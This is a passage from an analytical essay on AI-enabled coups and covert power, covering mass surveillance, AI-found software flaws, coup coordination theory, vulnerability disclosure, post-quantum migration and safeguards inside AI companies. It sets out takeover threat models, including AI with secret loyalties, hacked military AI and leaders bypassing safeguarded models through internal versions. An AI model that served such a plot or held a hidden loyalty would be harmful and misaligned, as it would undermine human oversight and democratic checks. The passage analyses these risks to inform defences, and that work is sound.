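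Even a model that refused consistently might not constrain the company that made it. Forethought points out that AI companies have internal versions of their models with few safeguards. Leaders who can switch to one of these don't have to rely on the public version.

Concentrating control among a few people also gives outsiders a better target. A reader who commented on Forethought's report feared hackers as much as leaders, because a hacker who impersonated a trusted person might achieve what a leader could. This worry is reasonable, since the NSA's hacking tools were stolen.

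### Reading everything

Reading everyone's messages used to take far too many people. In a country where 100 million people each send 50 messages a day, reading every message for five seconds would take about 870,000 people working eight-hour days. AI could remove most of this obstacle, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of large-scale surveillance.

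Judgement might then become the scarce resource. If AI wrongly flagged one in 10,000 of those messages as a sign of a plot, it would raise 500,000 false alarms a day. More AI could check the alarms and dismiss most of them, but leaders would still have to decide which complaints to take seriously. Nazi leaders may have deceived themselves about this before the purge of 1934. A ruler who doesn't mind punishing innocent people can tolerate more errors, though each error may create a new opponent.

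Cheap AI labour would also let officials use their existing powers more fully. Forethought points out that governments often lack the staff to enforce all their laws, and that AI could help them enforce the law selectively against political opponents. Selective enforcement requires no secret access, and it helps only people who already control the government.

### Smaller groups and shorter leads

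*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* applies Forethought's argument to a real model, Claude Mythos Preview. It argues that as hacking capabilities like those of Mythos spread, smaller coalitions will be able to cause serious political disruption, because a group wouldn't need overwhelming force if it could disrupt important systems during a crisis.

In the essay's scenario, the group still needs existing political, bureaucratic or security relationships to claim authority. The essay says Mythos makes the earlier parts of the scenario more plausible, but doesn't say the same about claiming authority.

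One reply to *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* is that exploits are rarely the decisive step in a coup. Motivated people in their twenties can already break into uncomfortably important systems with ordinary tools. They haven't taken over governments this way, which suggests that a shortage of exploits didn't stop them. Mythos might still matter if a plot needed many break-ins at once.

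Another reply is that exclusivity is temporary, since exploits found by Mythos would quickly lose their value if everyone could generate them. While it lasts, keeping the model private might further tempt politicians or plotters to gain control of the company, or tempt the company to seek power itself.

*The coup that arrived early* fairly describes Project Glasswing as a form of exclusive access, whatever Anthropic intended. But the project's partners included Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase, and a plotter would find it harder to keep an advantage over organisations that had the same model.

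In a Substack essay, Reddy compares AI to Britain's global telegraph network, which let Britain decide whose messages travelled quickly and securely. Britain's leverage weakened as rivals built other routes and radio made cables less essential. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, likewise expect highly capable AI models to remain widely available.

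Forethought replies that a lead of a few months could matter much more once AI speeds up AI research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. If progress were ten times faster, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the previous pace. The short gaps between models in late 2026 are therefore reassuring only if progress doesn't accelerate this much.

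A short lead could also make the holder act sooner, as Axelrod and Iliev's timing model implies for any secret that will probably expire. Suppose a group has a 30 percent chance of taking power now. If its access has a 90 percent chance of lasting another year, waiting makes sense if the group's chance of success will rise above 33 percent by then (0.3/0.9). If the access has only a 50 percent chance of lasting, the group's chance of success would have to rise above 60 percent.

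This leaves out what the group would lose by failing. If failing would be as bad for the group as succeeding would be good, it shouldn't try until its chance of success is above 50 percent, and its access may expire before then. If rivals catch up quickly, attempts might therefore be more hurried but also rarer.

Similar reasoning may explain why about half of coup attempts succeed. Capozza (2026), in *When Coups Win*, argues that plotters act as soon as their chances justify the risk of execution, so the success rate mostly reflects how much risk they will accept. That rate has barely changed as attempts have become rarer. According to On the Media's *Breaking News Consumers' Handbook*, attempts fell from roughly 12 a year in the 1960s to three or fewer by 2016. If Capozza is right, AI that made coups easier would mainly increase the number of attempts, so the danger could grow even if the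 success rate stayed steady.

### Doing without soldiers and officials

Universal access could replace soldiers only if the systems accessed could do soldiers' work. Forethought describes four ways someone could use military AI to take power. The AI's designers could give one leader too much authority over it, the AI could have a secret loyalty, someone could hack it, or someone could secretly build their own force. The first three require a state to have already deployed autonomous military systems widely.

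The systems wouldn't have to replace the whole army. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson says that controlling 10 percent of them could be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters kept other forces from intervening.

Secret access to messages is a poor substitute for this kind of force. In Capozza's model, a faction's power comes from arms, command and proximity, and extra numbers add nothing. By that reasoning, a million AI analysts would add nothing unless they could command armed people or machines. Himmler's advantage over Göring was that he could arrest people. Until armies rely heavily on autonomous systems, an intruder in their networks might cause chaos but couldn't make arrests.

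A new ruler also needs a functioning country. Davidson told the AXRP podcast about a military government in Ghana that handed power back because so many parts of society were dissatisfied with how it governed. He thinks sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refused to cooperate.

Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi are more sceptical in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*. They see AI, like markets and bureaucracies, as a way of reorganising relationships among people, and don't expect even artificial general intelligence to produce a truly post-human bureaucracy. If they are right, a ruler who automated the civil service would presumably still depend on people to supply it with information and carry out its decisions. But their essay concentrates on large language models, whereas Forethought assumes much more capable systems that can also do physical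 work.

### Why a secret group must act in public

As long as a group needs other people's obedience, those people have to know whom to obey. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argued in *Seizing Power* (2014) that the outcome of a coup depends on what soldiers expect one another to do. He studied attempts around the world from 1950 to 2000 and interviewed many officers who had joined or opposed coups in Ghana. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) reports that most of them said their political beliefs had little to do with their choice. They backed the likely winner out of self-interest and responsibility for their soldiers.

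Singh therefore sees a coup as a coordination game, which he defines as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted in Good Authority's *Anyone planning a coup should read this first*). Suppose ten commanders will each join a coup only if they expect at least five of the others to join. If they all expect it to succeed, they all join and it succeeds, but if they all expect it to fail, none of them joins and it fails, even if they dislike the government just as much. Plotters have traditionally tried to change these expectations by seizing a radio station and announcing that they had already won.

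A secret message to each of the ten commanders would work less well, because none of them would know whether the other nine had received it. Singh told On the Media that Twitter had the same weakness. It spreads information well but privately, while a broadcast creates common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the information and knows that everyone else does.

A covert group would therefore have to act in public at some point, and its secrecy would then become a handicap. During the failed Turkish coup of 2016, a newscaster read an anonymous statement. Singh thought the statement lacked credibility, because people assume a general will show his face only if he believes he can win. Singh also credits King Juan Carlos of Spain with defeating a coup in 1981 by appearing on television in military uniform to oppose it.

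Secret access could still help with the public part. According to Orbach, Singh argues that the Soviet plotters of 1991 had much more power than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but called off their attack on the parliament because they were almost certain their troops would disobey. Plotters who could read their officers' messages might better judge whether their troops would obey. Forethought also worries that officers might all come to rely on one AI system for advice, and that whoever controlled it could then make a coup seem certain to succeed.

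Orbach thinks Singh underrates ideology and civilians. Controlling communications doesn't necessarily change whom people consider legitimate. German officers trying to overthrow Hitler in July 1944 kept assuring their colleagues that the whole army was with them, but this stopped sounding credible once people knew Hitler was alive. In Japan in 1936, the emperor's opposition doomed a revolt by junior officers who regarded his authority as divine.

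The Turkish plotters seized a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's iPhone, and crowds surrounded the tanks. Orbach concludes that monopolising information in a modern country is nearly impossible. Universal access might make it easier, but if everyone's phones stopped working, people would realise something was wrong.

Singh's evidence is also of little use for understanding a takeover by machines. His definition of a coup attempt, quoted by Anderson (2016) in *A Dissertation on the Strategic Logic of Military Coups*, requires the involvement of some part of the state's military, police or security forces, so it would exclude a takeover by a private robot army. Robots that obeyed orders would also have no need to guess which side other robots would join.

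A leader already in office may never need a dramatic announcement. Davidson told AXRP that mature democracies have been fairly robust against military coups, but not nearly as robust against heads of state who gradually remove the checks on their power, as in Venezuela and Hungary. Such a leader has public authority and could use secret access for years while each step looked like ordinary politics. Singh's theory is therefore more reassuring about a company or a faction of officers than about a president. Publicity can still threaten a president, as it did when television stations broadcast one of Montesinos's tapes.

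### Whether institutions set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that how fast people and organisations change will determine how fast AI affects society. Kapoor and one of those colleagues, Narayanan, had made a related argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which gives electricity and the internet as examples of transformative but normal technologies.

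Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. If they are right, AI may make secret access easier to gain well before it makes that access easier to turn into power. A codebreaker can quickly check whether a key works, while turning access into power can depend on judgments that nobody can verify in advance, such as whether a general will stay loyal.

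This is only indirect evidence about politics, and the agents may improve. Davidson told AXRP that a few studies of AI persuasion had surprised him, including one that compared AI and human comments on Reddit, but he couldn't remember the details.

Institutions can also change faster under pressure. Forethought expects military competition to push armies to automate despite their caution, and thinks war or the threat of it could lead them to skip safeguards. Their caution would then provide the least protection in a crisis, when a leader could most easily justify taking emergency powers.

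Slow institutions also hold back defenders. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a tenfold acceleration in technology to a world where everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Replacing soldiers with robots requires waiting for an army to buy them, but a group that only wants to read its opponents' messages may not need any institution's cooperation. It could use what it learned for months before a court or legislature agreed to investigate.

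## Safeguards and the disputes over them

A court has to suspect something before it can investigate, but repairing software flaws and replacing old encryption can end a group's secret access even if nobody knows the group exists. In 1942, the German navy cut off Bletchley Park's access to U-boat messages when it added a fourth wheel to the U-boats' Enigma machines as a general precaution. Other safeguards try to ensure that someone outside the group knows enough to object.

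### Disclosure on a deadline

Independent researchers who find a software flaw usually tell the maker privately and give it a fixed period, often 90 days, to release a fix before they publish the details. The deadline keeps the maker from ignoring the report. Anyone who was secretly using the flaw also loses access to computers once their owners install the fix.

AI strains this arrangement. CEPA, a Washington think tank, points out that a model like Claude Mythos Preview can find vulnerabilities in hours that took a skilled researcher months to find. Repairs haven't sped up as much. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, reported in May that Mythos had found thousands of zero-days, more than 99 percent of which still had no fix when Anthropic announced the discoveries.

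Suppose a software maker can fix 20 flaws a week and receives reports of 1,000 at once. By a 90-day disclosure deadline it will have fixed about 257, and publishing the other 743 would reveal them to every attacker. A longer deadline would avoid this, but anyone already using the flaws would keep their access for longer. Repairing software faster would reduce both problems. Melissa Hathaway argues for this in an article summarised in Schneier on Security's *Vulnerability Disclosure in the Age of AI* (2026), which calls for large-scale coordination of fixes and investment in automated repair. People would still have to install the fixes, and many hadn't installed the one for EternalBlue two months after its release.

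### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

Intelligence agencies that find a flaw may want to use it. Since 2010 the United States has had a procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, for deciding whether to keep a flaw secret or tell the maker. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes how it works. The review board includes the CIA, the NSA, US Cyber Command and the departments of Justice, State, Energy and Homeland Security. The agency that found the flaw submits a description and a recommendation. The board's secretariat, which the NSA runs, has one business day to notify the other members, who have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If they can't agree, they vote. When the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency has seven business days to do so. When it decides to keep one secret, it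 reviews the decision every year.

The charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosing a flaw unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using it for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. Reviewers consider how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a fix. They weigh this against how useful the flaw is and whether another method would do the same job. They also consider relations with companies and allies.

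Very little of this reaches the public. ODNI's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* reports that the government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, 10 of which the board had first reviewed in earlier years. It doesn't give the number kept secret. The government has said that it discloses more than 90 percent of the flaws it reviews. If that rate held for the flaws first reviewed that year, of which 29 were disclosed, the board kept about three at most. This is consistent with an older estimate by the researcher Jason Healey, who told a hacker conference that the NSA probably had only dozens of flaws in its stockpile, according to Fortune (2016).

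These numbers leave out flaws that never reach the board. Agencies don't have to submit a flaw they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under certain agreements, though they must report how many they excluded. The intelligence agencies also don't record how many of the disclosed flaws were fixed.

An aide to Senator Ron Wyden told Zero Day that the public can't see how often agencies that want to use flaws outvote those that want to fix them. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, doubts that the board can judge the risk at all, since even Microsoft struggles to find out where other companies have embedded its code. Congress has required annual reports to its intelligence committees, but a president can change the rest of the process because it is only policy. For the first three years the agencies mostly didn't follow it, and the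 NSA did its own reviews without involving the rest of the board.

The process's one strength as a check on covert power is that officials with competing interests learn about a flaw that one agency would otherwise keep secret. But it depends on the agency submitting the flaw, which a group planning to seize power would be unlikely to do. It also doesn't bind a private company that finds a flaw in its own AI.

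The process may also be too slow for the number of flaws AI can find. According to *NSA Tests Anthropic's Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws* (Curry, 2026), the NSA had access to Mythos and reportedly used it to look for flaws in Microsoft's software. If agencies submitted 1,000 flaws a year, the board would have to decide about four every working day. It would probably start approving recommendations without much argument, and the competing interests would no longer affect its decisions.

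### Replacing the old encryption

Once a system replaces an older cryptographic method with post-quantum cryptography, a weakness in the older method's mathematics no longer helps anyone attack that system, whether they are the NSA, a foreign agency or a few people at an AI company. The change does not stop intruders who read messages on the device itself.

Moving to new encryption methods takes years because encryption is built into so many things. An organisation has to find every program and device that uses the old method, wait for suppliers to update them, and replace those that can't be updated. Both ends of a connection must support the new method, so a bank can't drop the old one until its customers have changed too. The new keys are also larger, which matters for small devices. A public key in the main new standard typically takes 1,184 bytes, compared with 32 for a common older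 method. Govind Pimpale's *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (AI Frontiers, 2026) cites a NIST estimate that systems have historically needed 10 to 20 years to adopt new algorithms.

Encrypted messages that someone has already copied remain vulnerable. A recorded internet conversation usually includes the public-key exchange at the start, in which the two sides agreed on a key for the rest. Anyone who later breaks that exchange can recover the key and read the messages, even if the message cipher is sound.

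The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a simple rule for this. Let x be the number of years a message must stay secret, y the number of years the sender needs to change its encryption, and z the number of years until someone can break the old encryption. Some messages will be exposed if:

x + y > z

A foreign ministry that needs its messages to stay secret for 20 years, and takes 5 years to switch to a new encryption method, is safe only if nobody can break the old one for 25 years. Switching in 2 years reduces this to 22. The faster switch protects three years of future messages, but it doesn't protect messages already sent. Those old messages could be valuable to a group seeking power at home, since people who are now judges or ministers may have written candidly when they were younger.

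Anyone with secret access can also learn from a published switch date when that access will end, which gives them a reason to act sooner. This risk seems worth accepting, because the alternative is to leave the access open.

The new methods could also fail. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE, a post-quantum candidate that had passed several rounds of NIST's tests, in about an hour on an ordinary PC. Many systems therefore combine an old method with a new one, so an eavesdropper has to break both.

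### If public-key encryption fails altogether

Pimpale also considers the worse possibility that AI might break every practical form of public-key encryption. Ordinary ciphers with a shared secret key would probably remain secure, because there are many ways to scramble data but only a few mathematical structures that let strangers agree on a key in public. Without public-key encryption, however, people who had never met would need someone to give them a shared key.

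An intermediary could give each customer a secret key on something like a SIM card, then use those keys to send a fresh key to both sides of a conversation. The intermediary could then read every conversation, and a government could order it to. Pimpale compares this arrangement to the Clipper chip of 1993, a telephone encryption chip whose keys the US government would have held.

He proposes splitting the job among, say, five providers in different countries, so that producing a key requires any three of them to cooperate. Mathematicians have known how to do this since the 1970s. Suppose the key is the number 7. Someone picks a curve that equals 7 at x = 0, such as 7 + 2x + x², and gives each provider one point on it. The first gets 10 (the value at x = 1), the second 15, the third 22, and so on. Any three providers can combine their points to work out the curve and therefore the key. Two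 points are consistent with any value at x = 0, so two providers learn nothing about the key if the curve is chosen at random and the arithmetic is suitable.

If each of five providers had an independent 10 percent chance of being corrupt or hacked, the chance that at least three were would be about 0.9 percent, compared with 10 percent for a single intermediary. No court order from one country could force all of them to help. But the 0.9 percent figure holds only if the providers are independent. An AI that found a flaw in software they all used might get into all five, and allied governments might ask each other for help.

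In the Crypto AG case, governments that distrusted one supplier could buy from another in a different country, but sometimes the same intelligence agencies controlled that one too. Customers of a split system would therefore need to know who really owned the five providers. Pimpale acknowledges that even a well-run split system would be weaker than today's end-to-end encryption, which doesn't require trusting a provider. He wants to build the system before anyone needs it, because a rushed version would probably protect privacy less. But if a government secretly broke public-key encryption, users might not know they needed to switch.

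### The NSA's proposals

In December 2026 the NSA was considering ways to control who could look for weaknesses in encryption, according to a Reuters report carried by Geo News. The agency had shared three proposals with AI companies. People in the industry would need US security clearances for sensitive cryptography work, companies would limit their customers' ability to find weaknesses in algorithms, and the NSA would be the first to see any significant AI findings in codebreaking. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal requirements, or who would enforce them.

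The case for the proposals is that an attack is most dangerous after it is discovered and before the move to new encryption is complete. During those years, a rival state or a criminal who stole the method could use it against nearly everyone. Limiting the work to a few cleared people reduces the number who could leak it, and stopping some of the work leaves less to steal. Anthropic and OpenAI said they were already strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop attacks on widely used cryptography.

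In a milder precedent from 1980, the National Science Foundation, which funds academic research, said it would coordinate its cryptography grants with the NSA while continuing to support the field, according to the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982). That December the foundation approved a proposal by Leonard Adleman, one of the three MIT researchers who had announced a public-key method in 1977. The NSA's other attempts at control were less successful. It first tried to prevent publication, then to control government standards, and in the 1990s turned to export controls, according to an essay from CIRSD, a think tank in Belgrade.

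Opponents argue that the new restrictions would mostly slow the defenders. Castro (2026), in *The Government Should Not Restrict AI Encryption Research*, points to the Clipper chip, in which the computer scientist Matt Blaze found a serious flaw. Blaze, an outsider, could find it because he was free to look. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that foreign companies would continue the research and that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". Foreign staff at American companies might also lose access to their own work. One of Reuters's sources said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months.

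If testing models' cryptographic abilities were banned, a company might not discover that its model could break encryption until after releasing it. Anthropic and OpenAI say they run these tests partly to learn what their models can do before release.

The dispute depends largely on how soon other people would make the same discoveries. If it took them 16 years, as it did with differential cryptanalysis, secrecy would give defenders plenty of time. But two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, which suggests the delay would now be short. This supports the critics' position on research. Still, it doesn't mean anyone should publish a working attack before people can switch, and Castro's own view is that researchers should disclose their findings responsibly.

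If a small group at a company found a way to read most encrypted traffic, a duty to tell the government would mean that at least one outside body knew. But giving the NSA the first look raises a separate problem, because the agency both protects American communications and breaks into foreign ones. Wheatley (2026), in *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research*, quotes Soghoian as saying that "you never know whether it is the sword or the shield calling the shots". The agency could learn of a weakness, use it, and delay telling anyone who might fix it. SHAMROCK and MINARET are reasons to take this risk seriously, and EternalBlue is a reason to doubt that the NSA could always keep such a secret safe. The proposal would be much easier to defend if the findings also went immediately to a body with no codebreaking role, and if there were a deadline for telling affected users.

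### Checks inside AI companies

Forethought recommends that AI companies share their most capable models with several independent institutions, so that no small group has exclusive access. This would strengthen the old constraint that rivals might be able to do the same thing. Project Glasswing was a limited version of such sharing. Sharing also gives thieves more targets. If each of 40 institutions had a 1 percent chance of losing the model in a year, there would be about a 33 percent chance that at least one would lose it. The choice of institutions also matters. A legislature's auditors might use a model to investigate a president, but software companies, which can use it to repair their products, have little reason to do so.

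Audits for secret loyalties would have to go beyond testing the finished model. Forethought wants auditors to also examine the training data and training code. The Swiss army couldn't prove tampering by examining a finished Crypto AG machine. The researchers who investigated Juniper's firewalls had more success because they could compare old and new versions of the software. Auditors could make similar comparisons if an AI company kept every version of its models and training code.

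Logs of who used a model, and for what, could provide the kind of evidence that MINARET's managers avoided creating when they left serial numbers off their reports. A company can make a log hard to alter without detection by storing with each entry a short fingerprint calculated from that entry and the previous fingerprint. Changing an old entry changes every fingerprint after it, so an outsider with a copy of a recent one would notice. But the log won't show use of a secret copy of the model running elsewhere. It is also useful only if someone independent reads it. Macedonia's legislators, for example, never used their right to inspect interception records.

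Protecting whistleblowers makes it more likely that one of the few people who know about a plot will reveal it. With five insiders, doubling each person's yearly chance of doing so from 10 to 20 percent would raise the chance that at least one does from 41 to 67 percent. The whistleblower also needs someone who can check the story. The former Crypto AG executive told the Swiss police the truth in 1977, but the operation continued for another four decades.

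Security clearances could restrict whistleblowing. American intelligence employees can take a classified complaint to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, but they risk prosecution if they take it to a newspaper. If cryptography researchers at AI companies needed clearances, the same limits could apply to them, and they would have fewer people to tell if they thought the NSA was misusing a discovery.

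Forethought admits that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards it proposes while seizing power. But it argues that no single leader could remove some of them, such as government oversight of a company, and that leaders may never consider a coup unless they see a clear opportunity. The second point is plausible for a company executive who would have to defeat several safeguards at once, but less reassuring for a head of state, who may appoint the overseers and can replace them one at a time.
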